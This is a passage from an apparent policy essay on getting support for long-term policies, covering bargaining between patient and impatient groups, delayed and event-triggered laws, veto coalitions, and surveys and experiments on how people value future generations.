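The greedy country also has less reason to fight. With thousandfold growth, an equal split adds ln(1,000), or about 6.9, to each country's utility. Taking 90% would add ln(1,800), or about 7.5, to the greedy country's utility. If a failed grab would leave it no richer than it is today, the equal split is the better choice when the chance of failure is above 8%. With growth of only 50%, the equal split adds 0.4 and taking 90% adds 1.0, so the grab is worth attempting unless the chance of failure exceeds 59%. Taking 90% adds about 0.6 more than the equal split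 in both cases, but the greedy country has more to lose when growth is higher.

An article version, also titled *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, describes several limits to this reasoning. Growth cannot satisfy everyone who wants to be richer than their neighbours or to have power over them. Countries may also fear what a rival will do with its new wealth, although the article claims that strong enough defences could remove that fear. Finally, countries have to see the expansion coming and make one decision about all of it, because a series of small decisions would bring back the incentives of slow growth.

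Drexler acknowledged in 2018 that few governments would take such abundance seriously. He proposed using unofficial talks to prepare draft agreements that would be ready when events changed governments' minds. Most long-term policies cannot be delayed until then, and a pension reform or a flood defence offers no thousandfold gain, so somebody still has to be paid to accept it.

### When compromise fails

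Drexler's result changes if one party's wants have no limit. Suppose a country values every unit of resources equally, however much it already has. It would then value 90% of the thousandfold total 80% more than half of it, and would accept a 44% chance of ending up no richer than today to try for 90% rather than settle for half.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that compromise works best between parties who want different things, or who can get nearly everything they want from a small share of the resources. If most people would be content with a good society in our own galaxy, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere, the majority can have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. A single arrangement may also satisfy both parties. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to build a society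 whose members have plenty of both.

Parties who all want as much as possible, and don't care when they get it, have much less to trade, even if their values look similar. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob will each probably get more from a deal with Claudia than from one with each other, since nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Similarly, two movements that want the same budget for different research programmes may find it easier to bargain with outsiders than with each other.

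Threats are a more serious danger. An impatient group that refuses to join the fund leaves the patient group no worse off. But if it threatens to empty an existing reserve unless the patient group pays, the patient group ends up worse off than if the impatient group had never been there, whether or not it gives in. Forethought thinks that carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources, because on many moral views terrible outcomes count for more than good ones. People who have moral objections to making threats could also lose most of what they have to people who don't. A law against threats might help, but Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to one. Little research on threats has been published, partly because spreading it could give people ideas for making them.

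Ord describes a milder version of the problem, in which someone starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord isn't very worried about this, since people would withdraw their offers if they saw the offers making things worse. His argument is less reassuring for a government that must renew a coalition every few years and cannot easily withdraw its offers.

Compromise also fails to protect people who have no part in the bargaining. If a handful of people hold all the power, a fair bargain between them may leave out most of humanity's values. Majority rule spreads power more widely, but a majority can ban something that matters a great deal to a minority, even if the majority cares little about it.

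The timing of a bargain matters too. People may settle for ordinary comforts before they are rich, but once they are very rich, they may have only unlimited wants left. This is a reason to make agreements before people become much richer. But Forethought expects very advanced AI to make contracts easier to enforce, which would be a reason to wait.

### Future people as partners

The people who will be alive when the fund pays out are missing from all of these bargains. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*, suggests thinking of their representation as cooperation across time. Each generation would give weight to its successors' wishes, just as it would have liked its predecessors to give weight to its own. Baumann argues that every generation could be better off this way than if each followed only its own values.

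This differs from an ordinary bargain because the repayment is indirect. Baumann notes that we cannot repay people in the past, since most of them cared mainly about what happened in their own time. People in 2150 will have the same difficulty repaying us, because they could honour only our wishes about their time, for instance by keeping a forest we planted. And a generation that neglects its successors has already received everything its predecessors left it, so nobody can punish it by withholding those benefits. The argument therefore gives people a reason to consider future generations out of fairness, but little incentive to do so.

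One way to encourage people to govern well would be to give every citizen a financial share that pays out in 100 years, with the amount depending on how much people then approve of what earlier generations did. If people alive now governed well, they could sell their shares for more. However, at a discount rate of 5%, a payout of 100 in a century is worth less than 1 today.

Future approval may also be a poor guide to what people should do now. Baumann imagines a world divided between Red and Blue ideologies, either of which could win permanently. If Red wins, later generations will be Red and approve of the victory, and the same is true of Blue. Baumann suggests also measuring how well future people live and whether their opinions are really their own.

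Creating a body to represent the future is difficult in practice because people who don't care about the future have little reason to do it, and those who already care may not need one.

### Laws that start later

A government could postpone a cost instead of paying people to accept it. At a discount rate of 5%, a cost of 10 that arrives in 20 years has a present value of 3.8. If the fund still paid out in year 50, the impatient group would give up 3.8 to gain 8.7 in present value, and would join without being paid.

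But a programme that starts 20 years late will usually deliver its benefits late too. If the payout moves to year 70, the impatient group values it at 3.3 and still loses by joining, though its loss shrinks from 1.3 to 0.5. The patient group's gain falls from 50.8 to 41.6, so that group would do better to pay the 2 and start immediately.

Delay is more useful when the people who must approve a reform would personally lose from it. A legislator who won office under the current voting rules may oppose changing them next year but may accept a change that takes effect after retirement. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015), in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, argue that long delays could lead legislators to judge constitutional amendments less selfishly. They call this "sunrise lawmaking" and identify six examples in the US Constitution, at least one of which they regard as a warning. Because legislators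 could use delay to impose a law on people who cannot vote them out, Herz-Roiphe and Grewal would reserve it for reforms that give later generations more power to govern themselves. The fund would probably not qualify, because it would make people in 20 years pay for a decision they had no part in.

Some evidence suggests that delaying the start of a policy increases support for it. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, ran four experiments on choices that people think they should make but don't want to. In one, participants considered a law that would reduce fuel use by raising petrol prices. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*, more of them supported the law if it would start in a few years than if it would start as soon as possible. Rogers thinks this is because people judge distant plans by their purpose and immediate ones by their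 consequences. He may be right, but the effect of waiting a few years is weak evidence about the effect of waiting several decades.

The economist Robin Hanson draws a more cautious lesson from the same research. In *Beware Commitment*, he argues that people like to endorse ideals from a distance but avoid arrangements that would force them to live up to those ideals. If he is right, people may support the delayed petrol law now and turn against it as the date approaches.

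Delay can also make a policy seem less urgent. In *Save More Today or Tomorrow*, Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment on retirement saving with 5,196 people. Offering people the options of saving more now or later side by side reduced the amount they saved. In two further studies, people who saw both options together inferred that saving was not urgent. Offering the later date only to people who had already refused to start now had the opposite effect. If legislators react like savers, which nobody has shown, campaigners should ask for an immediate start and offer a delay only if legislators refuse. Campaigners may still struggle to find a sponsor, since voters will not see any results for decades.

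A delayed law's greatest weakness is that a later government can repeal it before it starts. Suppose the patient group pays the impatient group 0.5 to support the version of the fund that starts in year 20. When that year arrives, the impatient group will again face a cost of 10 for a payout worth 8.7. It will want to repeal the law, and it will already have spent the 0.5. Even before then, if elections are held every four years and each carries a 10% chance of repeal, the law has only a 59% chance of lasting until year 20.

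Legislators cannot easily prevent this. The legal scholars Levinson and Sachs explain that scholars and judges generally reject laws written to be unrepealable, because a present majority should not "bind the hands of future decision makers". Politicians have other ways to make a policy last, but a law that hasn't taken effect has no beneficiaries who would fight to keep it.

Fagan (2016), in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, proposes tying a law to an event instead of a date. For example, a carbon tax could begin only if average temperatures rose 1.2 degrees above pre-industrial levels. People who doubt that the climate is warming would expect never to pay the tax, while people who expect warming would expect it to start. Their disagreement about the facts would therefore give both groups a reason to support the law. This approach is less suitable for dangers that give no warning,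 and by the time temperatures reach the threshold, some of the damage may be irreversible.

### How vetoes narrow the options

Every partner with a veto can rule out policies. Suppose a third, distrustful group now has to agree to the fund. It is as patient as the patient group and is sure that later governments will collect the money, but it thinks there is only a 10% chance that they will pay out what they promised.

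The three groups consider four policies. The table gives the value of each policy to each group today, compared with doing nothing.

| Policy, with the cost and payout for each group | Patient | Impatient | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund: pay 10 now, get 100 in year 50 | +50.8 | −1.3 | −3.9 |
| Late-payment fund: pay 10 in year 20, get 100 in year 50 | +52.6 | +5.0 | −2.1 |
| Protected fund: pay 15 now, get a guaranteed 100 in year 50 | +45.8 | −6.3 | +45.8 |
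| Small scheme: pay 1 now, get 2 next year | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 |

Acting alone, the patient group could choose any of these policies. If it needs only the impatient group's consent, it can choose the late-payment fund or the small scheme. If it needs only the distrustful group's consent, it can choose the protected fund or the small scheme. If it needs both groups' consent, it can choose only the small scheme, which is the weakest of the policies and hardly a long-term one. The protected fund would be worth about 29 times as much to the three groups combined.

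Side payments can make some of the better policies possible again. The patient and distrustful groups could each give the impatient group 3.5 to accept the protected fund, and all three would gain. But they would have to pay now, and their own gains are 50 years away. If neither could pay more than 2.5, they could not get the impatient group to accept the protected fund. The patient group could still pay the distrustful group 2.2 to accept the late-payment fund, as long as it paid in advance. The ordinary fund would still be too expensive, because the patient group would have to pay both other groups.

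In real coalitions, paying some groups for their consent gives others a reason to invent objections. Some groups will object on principle and refuse any payment. Adding partners helps only if what they bring, such as money, votes or the ability to carry out the policy, makes up for the options they rule out.

The patient group could try to avoid the veto. Under majority rule, it and the impatient group could pass the late-payment fund without paying anyone. The distrustful group would then expect to lose 2.1, and would have 20 years to find allies and repeal the law before the first payment.

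## What opinion surveys find about future generations

In the bargaining examples, a patient group had to pay others who cared less about the future. If most people already want to protect future generations, that group has fewer people to pay. Large majorities in surveys say they want this, but support falls when the question includes a price.

### Support for 20 measures in the United States

In July 2024, psychologists at Arizona State University and Boston College asked 1,000 American adults about 20 measures for future generations. They weighted the answers to match the national population on age, income, party and other characteristics. Respondents rated each measure from 1 (strongly oppose) to 6 (strongly support). Ratings of 4 ("somewhat support") or higher counted as support. Support ranged from 69.9% to 86.8% and averaged about 80%. Majorities of Democrats and independents supported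 all 20 measures, and majorities of Republicans supported 19.

| Measure | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee to check that spending on future generations is honest and successful | 86.8% | 91.2% | 83.6% |
| Retirement age of 75 for federal judges | 77.6% | 85.1% | 70.7% |
| Outside council to research long-term trends | 72.8% | 84.1% | 62.8% |
| Semi-independent think tank to speak for future generations | 71.0% | 84.3% | 58.0% |
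| Act of Congress to shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy | 69.9% | 91.4% | 47.9% |

The psychologists had used a pilot survey of 600 people to pick the 20 most popular measures from a list of 50. The 80% average therefore overstates support for such measures in general, though only two of the 50 had less than 50% support in the pilot. The scale also had no neutral point, so people with no opinion had to lean for or against.

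The choice of measures is a bigger problem. Six of the 20 concern retirement ages, access to voting or Social Security, and someone can want judges to retire at 75 without thinking about the distant future. One of these would reform Social Security "through lowering the cost of living", which few people would oppose. Most of the others are proposals for reports, research, training or advice. None of the 20 mentions pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI.

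No item gave a cost or named anything the government would have to cut, and the psychologists acknowledge that support might be lower if one did. The fossil fuel act came closest to stating a cost, since it named something people would have to give up. It had the least support of the 20 and by far the widest gap between the parties. But Americans were already divided over climate policy, so the gap may have little to do with cost.

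### What people think others want

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people hold a view but believe that most others do not. To measure it, the psychologists asked a second national sample of 1,000 people to guess what percentage of Americans supported each of the 20 measures. The average guess was about 41%. Guesses for individual measures were 28 to 46 percentage points too low, and Democrats and Republicans were wrong by similar amounts.

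People who wrongly think they are in a minority may keep quiet, and a legislator who makes the same mistake may never introduce a bill that would be popular. This study did not survey legislators, however.

Some of the gap may come from how the psychologists measured it. They counted people who "somewhat" supported a measure as supporters, but people guessing how many Americans "support" it may have had firmer support in mind. Anyone who had no idea and answered 50% would also have been about 30 points too low on average. The average guess was below 50%, so such answers cannot explain the whole gap.

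Respondents may also have noticed that Congress rarely passes such measures and concluded that the public doesn't much want them. The psychologists suggest that people find it easier to believe this than to believe their political system is failing. But the respondents may be partly right, because support can be broad and still too weak to influence anyone's vote. The psychologists later ran experiments on raising support, and in one they told people the survey's true figures.

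In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, three members of the team, Law, Young and Syropoulos, also studied how far ahead people's concern extends. They used two online samples of 499 Americans, with quotas for age, gender, race and party. People in the first sample saw a list of the present generation and the next 50, each lasting 25 years, and said how much moral concern each one deserved. They also said how many future generations people should consider when making collective decisions, and how many generations elected officials should consider when making laws. People in the second sample guessed the average American's answers.

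| Question | Average answer | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| How many generations ahead does moral concern reach? | 28 | 21 |
| How many should count in collective decisions? | 17 | 13 |
| How many should officials consider when making laws? | 16 | 13 |

Sixteen generations is 400 years, far longer than any government plans for. But the answers to the two questions about decisions varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. A minority who gave very high numbers probably pulled the averages well above the typical answer. The first question also included even the slightest moral concern.

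People underestimated each other's concern here too, but this is hardly pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense, because someone who guesses 13 generations still believes that other Americans want their officials to think more than 300 years ahead. In an article for The Conversation, two of the researchers suggest that people may underestimate this concern because they rarely hear anyone express it.

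### Equal concern at any distance

The national surveys also included a scale for identifying people whose concern for future generations stays high however far away those generations are. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with seven statements, one of which is the definition of longtermism. They rate each statement four times, for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. Those who average at least 75 for each of the four times count as having "impartial intergenerational beneficence". They made up 23% of the first national sample and 20% of the second. Most other people's concern declines the further away future generations are.

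The name somewhat overstates the views of the people it covers. A person whose score drops from 100 to 75 still qualifies, and respondents were not asked whether future people matter as much as people alive today. The result therefore does not show that a fifth of Americans are strong longtermists.

This group's average support for the 20 measures was 4.9 on the six-point scale, compared with 4.3 for everyone else. The difference remained after the psychologists allowed for age, social class, religiosity and conservatism. Both averages are above "somewhat support", so the measures were also popular outside the most committed fifth of the population.

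The scale also predicts behaviour to a small extent. Its developers gave 1,197 people the tedious task of picking out certain two-digit numbers from pages full of them. Each page they finished earned 10 to 30 cents for a charity that protects future generations. People with high and steady concern finished an average of 3.3 pages out of a possible 12, while the others finished 2.1.

An earlier version of the scale revealed a problem with asking about the distant future. The developers asked 903 people about one period at a time, in random order, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was nearly the same whether people were first asked about 100 years from now (6.10) or 10,000 years (6.05). But people who started with 100 years averaged only 5.52 when they were later asked about 10,000 years. People seem to readily agree that the future matters, whatever the date, and to lower their answers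 only when they have a nearer date to compare. A survey that asks about a single distant date may therefore record more concern for that date than people would show if they had to choose between dates.

### Legal protection for future people

Martínez and Winter (2021), in *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,061 American adults how much the law protects nine groups, and how much it should, on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI in the title was one of the groups, and future people made up two more. Five of the nine show the pattern:

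| Group | Protection now, as respondents see it | Protection they want |
|---|---|---|
| People in the country today | 61.9 | 93.7 |
| The environment | 40.4 | 84.8 |
| Unborn people who will live within 100 years | 34.4 | 70.0 |
| People who will live more than 100 years from now | 24.9 | 63.0 |
| Corporations | 79.7 | 48.1 |

Respondents wanted about two and a half times as much legal protection for people in the far future as they thought the law now gives. In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Martínez and Winter write that this gap is larger than for any other group. In the American survey, that is true of the ratio of desired to current protection, but the difference in points is larger for the environment (44) than for people in the far future (38).

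They also report that liberals and conservatives gave broadly similar answers, and conclude that protecting the far future is "a democratic mandate". That conclusion is too strong, because respondents could give every group more protection without taking any from another, and they wanted more protection for every group except corporations. People in the far future ranked seventh of the nine groups by how much protection respondents wanted for them, behind animals and trade unions.

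Support was also lower for a specific legal power, the right to sue. About 62% of respondents accepted that people in the far future include at least some "persons" in the legal sense, but only 41% thought people in the far future should have the right to bring a lawsuit in at least some cases. For corporations, the group respondents least wanted to protect, 67% supported that right. Some respondents may have wondered how someone who doesn't exist yet could go to court.

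Martínez and Winter asked more than 500 legal academics in English-speaking countries similar questions, and they also wanted much more protection for the far future. About 75% agreed that there are feasible and predictable ways for the law to influence the world more than 100 years from now, but only 41% agreed when the period was more than 1,000 years. Many experts who want the law to protect the very distant future may therefore doubt that it can.

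### Evidence from other countries

Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) combined studies covering 161,633 people in 35 countries and found that a sense of responsibility to future generations was widespread. It was less closely tied to political ideology than a sense of personal responsibility for reducing climate change was. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports a survey of 2,938 people in ten countries, including Japan, Mexico and South Africa. Respondents widely favoured more legal protection for future people, and in some lawmaking scenarios they put future people's interests ahead of those of people alive today.

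Some ways of representing the future are much more popular than others. In *Potential Institutions for Future Generations*, Fairbrother (2024) surveyed roughly 1,000 people in each of Sweden, Brazil, India, Italy, Nigeria and the United States on ten possible institutions. A council of experts was the most popular in every country except the United States, where it came fourth. People also tended to like reserved seats in parliament for members under 35, a rule that legislators must debate a law's effects on future generations, and a right to sue the government on their behalf. This last result seems inconsistent with the 41% in Martínez and Winter's survey, but Fairbrother's question made clear that living people would bring the case.

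Lowering the voting age to 15 was unpopular everywhere, perhaps partly because every respondent was an adult. Making future generations pay for programmes that mainly benefit them was also unpopular everywhere, even though it was the only option that would have spared respondents a cost. They may have thought it unfair, or they may have found it easy to turn down a saving that was only hypothetical.

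In the 2024 survey, Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of all 20 measures, but Fairbrother found that Americans on the right were, if anything, more favourable to the institutions. None of Fairbrother's ten descriptions mentions climate or energy, and the panels also differed. How partisan the issue looks probably depends a good deal on which measures researchers ask about.

Fairbrother also reminded some respondents, chosen at random, that representing future generations better would probably mean paying more for things that benefit those generations. The reminder had no detectable effect on their answers, but it gave no amount and may have been too vague to make anyone think about their own money. The samples came from paid online panels, and the Indian and Nigerian samples contained too many young, urban and educated people to represent their countries.

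### Choosing between generations, and naming a price

Instead of asking whether people care about the future, researchers can make them choose who benefits. Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*, did this with nearly 10,000 British adults. Each person chose one of three policies, either for saving lives or for preventing disastrous floods. One policy helped their own generation most, and the others gave equal or greater benefits to their children's and grandchildren's generations. Only about one person in eight chose their own generation when the policy was about saving lives, according to Cambridge University Press' *Does Society Want Policies That Benefit Future Generations?*

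Older research seemed to show the opposite. Graham and colleagues cite a 1994 American survey in which the typical respondent valued saving one life today as much as saving six in 25 years or 45 in 100 years. These answers imply discount rates of about 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a century, well above what most experts on discounting recommend. But in a later American study, 80% of people chose to save 100 lives in each of three generations (their own, their children's and their grandchildren's) rather than 300 in their own.

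The results may differ because people think of their own family when asked about "your grandchildren's generation" but of nobody in particular when asked about "a hundred years from now". Respondents may also have chosen an even split, with 100 lives for each generation, because it looked fair. The results on grandchildren could give campaigners some encouragement, but they show little about how people would treat a generation that nobody alive today will meet.

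The best evidence on cost comes from a British survey of 1,859 people, chosen at random and interviewed in person. Graham, de Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Willingness to pay for policies to reduce future deaths from climate change*, told them that climate change could cause 7,000 more deaths a year in the UK by 2050, and 12,000 more by a later date. They then asked whether people would pay a certain amount in extra tax every month for ten years to prevent the increase. Each person heard only one price:

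| Extra tax per month | Willing to pay |
|---|---|
| £1 | 78% |
| £2 | 70% |
| £5 | 60% |
| £10 | 51% |
| £20 | 46% |

Support at £1 a month is close to the average for the 20 American measures. At £20 a month, or £2,400 over the ten years, it falls short of a majority. People in the highest income group had about twice the odds of agreeing as those in the lowest, so some of those who refused may have cared just as much but had less money. A fifth of people refused even £1, and they presumably objected to something other than the price. People who thought the effects of climate change were not at all serious were far less likely to agree to pay.

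The later date was 2080 for some respondents and 2115 for others, but this made no significant difference. Graham and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not discount the more distant deaths any further. Respondents may also have paid little attention to the date, as people seem to have done when the American psychologists asked about 100 or 10,000 years.

The researchers estimated that the median person was willing to pay about £14 a month, far more than the $5 a year that Shulman and Thornley used to illustrate what Americans might pay for refuges. But many people alive now, including some of the respondents, would be among those saved in 2050, so respondents were partly offering to pay to protect themselves and their families. The payment was also hypothetical, since saying yes did not raise anyone's taxes.

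## Experiments on why people prefer earlier policy benefits

In the British survey on climate deaths, people would pay about as much tax to prevent deaths by 2115 as by 2080. But experiments that compare a wider range of delays usually find that people prefer earlier benefits, and some also test which of the possible reasons for discounting explains this preference.

### A pension reform with three possible dates

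*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports the first experiment on whether the timing of a policy's benefits affects public support for it. American adults were asked about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, which is funded by a tax on wages and will run short of money as the population ages. The reform would immediately raise the average worker's tax and cut the typical pensioner's benefits by $300 a year each. The savings would prevent much larger tax rises and benefit cuts when the shortfall came. Respondents were randomly told that it would come in 5, 10 or 40 years.

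*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2008), an earlier draft, gives detailed results for the first 1,067 respondents. About 59% opposed the reform. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), predicted support was 0.45 when the benefits were 5 years away, 0.40 at 10 years and 0.35 at 40 years. The 0.10 gap between the shortest and longest delays is about as large as the gap between people with and without a university degree. Half of it came between the 5-year and 10-year delays, and the further drop between 10 and 40 years was not statistically significant.

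The experiment may understate the effect of a 40-year wait, because many people didn't believe the date they read. The median respondent in the 40-year group later said they thought Social Security would run into trouble in 20 years.

But a longer delay also made the reform a worse deal. The extra taxes would last until the money ran short, so a worker would pay $1,500 in all in the 5-year group and $12,000 in the 40-year group. The yearly return fell from about 15% to about 2%. To check whether this explained the result, Jacobs and Matthews gave some people versions in which the benefit grew with the delay. The effect of timing did not change significantly, but one of these comparisons involved only 180 people and could have missed a large difference.

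### Impatience or distrust

To reduce people's doubts directly, Jacobs and Matthews also told about a third of respondents that experts agreed the plan would work and that similar reforms had gone smoothly. This raised their confidence in the reform by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then compared people who already differed in how much they trusted the government with money. Among those who thought it wastes "a lot" of tax revenue, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away than when they were 5 years away. Among those who thought it wastes less, the delay had no detectable effect.

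This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The estimate comes from a group of 193 people, and the difference between the trusting and the distrustful is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Jacobs and Matthews also tried a general measure of trust in government and questions about whether politicians are crooked or serve special interests, but none of these changed the effect of timing. Testing several measures makes it more likely that one will appear to matter by chance. Still, it makes sense that the question about waste would matter most, since the government would have to look after the money for decades.

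The published article draws on more evidence, including a second round of interviews later in 2008. Jacobs and Matthews also sorted the reasons people gave for their views, separating impatience from uncertainty and from worries about affording the costs now. They concluded that much of the preference for earlier benefits came from uncertainty about whether the policy would have the promised effects and whether later politicians would keep to it. They found little evidence of impatience, or of people wanting to delay the cost until they could better afford it. In the bargaining example, distrust of later governments increased what the impatient group required for its consent by more than impatience did. These results suggest that distrust may also matter more than impatience among real voters.

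A real reform would probably lose more support than the one in the experiment. Among distrustful people in the 2008 data, timing had about a fifth more effect on willingness to pay the costs than on a measure that also included general support. Respondents saw only a short reminder of those costs, whereas opponents in a real campaign would repeatedly bring up the costs and the government's record.

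### Who handles the money

A government can't easily make people trust it, but it can choose who runs a policy. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews used three experiments with representative samples of Americans to test whether that choice affects support. They describe the results in more detail in a summary, *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015).

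In the first experiment, people considered raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher when local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers would manage the repairs than when Congress would. Jacobs and Matthews traced the difference to people's confidence that the institution would keep its promise. This is better evidence about trust than the pension experiment, because Jacobs and Matthews randomly assigned the institution each person read about.

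Conservatives responded most, and their support doubled when local governments replaced Congress. Jacobs and Matthews infer that most conservatives want good roads as much as liberals do but have less faith in officials. That may be right, but some conservatives also prefer local government on principle, and would favour the local version even if they trusted Congress to fix the roads.

The other two experiments varied the rules for spending the money. People were more willing to pay when the tax would go into a trust fund, a separate account reserved for one purpose. This held for goods as different as environmental protection and border control. Giving the decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people. An independent body set up to protect a long-term policy might therefore keep politicians away from the money without making voters more willing to pay.

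Trust funds have limits too. Social Security has one, which its critics call an accounting fiction. People may also trust a separate account to last through a bridge repair but not for 50 years.

### Saving lives within and beyond one's own lifetime

People might also prefer earlier benefits because they expect to be alive to enjoy them. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. The 2,405 British participants came from an online panel, with about 800 in each of three age groups: 20 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 or over. Each person made eight choices between two imaginary policies for saving British lives. The policies differed in four ways:

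- the number of lives saved, from 500 to 100,000
- the total cost, from £10 million to £500 million
- the policy area, such as healthcare or natural disasters
- the delay before the policy paid off

Half of the participants saw the delay as a number of years, up to 100. The other half read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it, or long after it.

If a feature made no difference, people would choose policies with it half the time. Barnfield measured how much each feature raised or lowered that chance, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The oldest group were 32 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off in 100 years than one that paid off within 10. For example, they might have chosen the slower policies 34% of the time and the faster ones 66%. For a 50-year delay, the drop was 19 points.

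If people mainly wanted to live to see a policy's benefits, their support should fall sharply as the benefits are delayed past about the time they expect to die, and much less with delays before or after that point. The table compares the drop around that time with the drop over a later interval, when nearly everyone in the group would expect to be dead. Because the intervals differ in length, the table also gives each drop per decade.

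| Age group | Interval around expected death | Drop | Drop from year 65 to year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Year 50 to year 65 | 4 points (2.7 per decade) | 12 points (3.4 per decade) |
| 35 to 54 | Year 30 to year 50 | 7 points (3.5 per decade) | 10 points (2.9 per decade) |
| 55 and over | Year 10 to year 30 | 10 points (5.0 per decade) | 8 points (2.3 per decade) |

In the two younger groups, support fell at about the same rate in both periods. In the oldest group, support fell twice as fast around the time they expected to die, which could suggest selfishness. But it fell another 9 points between years 30 and 50, when most of them would already be dead, so there was no special drop at death. Participants who read descriptions instead of numbers behaved similarly. They were 8 points less likely to choose a policy whose benefits came shortly after their lifetime than one whose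 benefits came within it, and another 6 points less likely if the benefits came long after.

Barnfield later asked 1,995 of the participants how long they expected to live, and the pattern was the same when the analysis used their estimates. Parents and people without children responded to delay in much the same way, as did people on the left and right. Even participants who most strongly endorsed caring about everyone's well-being, near or far, preferred earlier benefits about as much as others did.

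Barnfield suggests that uncertainty, which grows steadily with time, is the most likely explanation. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment didn't vary or measure uncertainty. Impatience also remains a possible explanation even with one selfish motive ruled out, because people can be impatient on behalf of their whole society.

The number of lives saved had a larger effect than the delay. Participants much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the distant future to saving 500 within their own lifetime. But 100,000 is 200 times as many as 500, and over a century that is enough to outweigh a discount rate of up to

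200^(1/100) − 1 ≈ 5.4% a year

Even someone who discounted future lives at 5% a year, far more than most experts on discounting would accept, should therefore choose the policy that saves more lives. The measured importance of lives relative to timing depends partly on the range of numbers the researcher offers. If the policies had saved between 500 and 1,000 lives, timing would probably have looked more important.

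The choices were also hypothetical, and even the most expensive policy would have cost only about £7 for each person in Britain.

### Where the Finnish and Japanese results differ

In a Finnish experiment published in 2021, Christensen and Rapeli found a much weaker preference for early benefits. They asked 830 people to make seven choices between policies on subjects such as health, education and immigration. Policies that paid off in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those that paid off within 2 years. A delay of 20 to 30 years lowered the chance of choosing a policy by only 3.7 percentage points, while a large tax increase lowered it by 19 points.

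Part of the reason may be that the Finnish participants also read how likely each policy was to work. If people dislike delay mainly because it makes benefits less certain, telling them the odds should make the delay matter less. But the Finnish policies had seven features, compared with four in Barnfield's study, so participants may have paid less attention to each one.

Christensen and Rapeli also found that political trust made no significant difference to the effect of delay. This result conflicts less with Jacobs and Matthews than it seems to, because Christensen and Rapeli measured general trust in parliament, politicians and parties, and a general measure made no difference in Jacobs and Matthews' American data either. Only 87 of the Finns had high trust, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Participants were less supportive of policies decided by the European Union, which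 Finns trust less than their own parliament. This fits the American finding that people care who is in charge. Neither study settles whether distrust explains the effect of delay, although there is fairly good evidence that trusted institutions attract more support.

Barnfield modelled the British experiment on a Japanese one by Sparkman and colleagues, who found that support fell at a roughly constant rate as the delay grew to 50 years. They also varied where the beneficiaries lived, and support dropped suddenly when a policy would help only people in other countries. People therefore seem to treat a national border as a sharper dividing line than any particular date.

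Another Japanese study found the opposite result on timing. *Time Discounting, Ambiguity Aversion, and Preferences for Future Environmental Policies* describes an online survey of 2,906 people whose average discount rate for environmental benefits was negative, meaning they valued later benefits more. The preference for earlier benefits is therefore common but not universal, even within one country.

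None of these experiments tested delays longer than 100 years. A straight-line decline in support cannot continue indefinitely, because the chance of choosing a policy cannot fall below zero. Support might level off after a few centuries, or people might stop taking the question seriously, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

### When people start to think further ahead

If distrust fully explained why people prefer earlier benefits, making them more patient would not increase their support for long-term policies. Researchers have found this hard to test, partly because ordinary measures of patience also pick up people's dislike of risk. In *Measuring time preferences in large surveys*, Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) adapted a laboratory method that separates the two by having people divide money between earlier and later payments. Patience on this measure predicted attitudes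 to a local investment with delayed benefits, but not support for more complex long-term policies. The study compared different people, however, and patient people may differ from impatient ones in many other ways.

Gazmararian (2024), in *Valuing the Future*, looked at whether the same people changed their views when they became parents. The study used surveys that 9,500 Americans answered in 2010, 2012 and 2014. During that time, 187 had or adopted a first child. Gazmararian compared the change in the new parents' views with the change among similar people who did not become parents, which removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups. Becoming a parent raised support for immediate action on climate change by 4.3 percentage points. The effect lasted at least two years and then began to weaken.

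A shift of 4.3 percentage points among 187 people is equivalent to about eight of them changing their minds, so the estimate depends on very few people. The survey question also didn't mention a cost. Gazmararian checked for other explanations and found no sign that support was already rising before the child arrived, or that parents had become more liberal in general. Still, a new child changes more in a person's life than how far ahead they think, and those other changes could explain the shift.

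Gazmararian therefore ran two more experiments to test that part of the explanation. In the first, half of 2,006 American adults read a message asking them to think about their children, or to imagine having some. In the second, some of 1,269 parents wrote about their hopes for their children. In both, these people became slightly more willing to give something up for the future, by 0.17 and 0.11 standard deviations. They also became more willing to pay for climate policy, and statistical analysis suggests that thinking further ahead was part of the reason. This conclusion requires assuming that nothing else drove both changes, and in the second experiment the result is sensitive to that assumption.

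These findings are consistent with Barnfield's result that parents and non-parents respond to delay in the same way. Having a child may make people care more about the future without making them more willing to wait when two policies would do the same amount of good.

### Giving more power to the young

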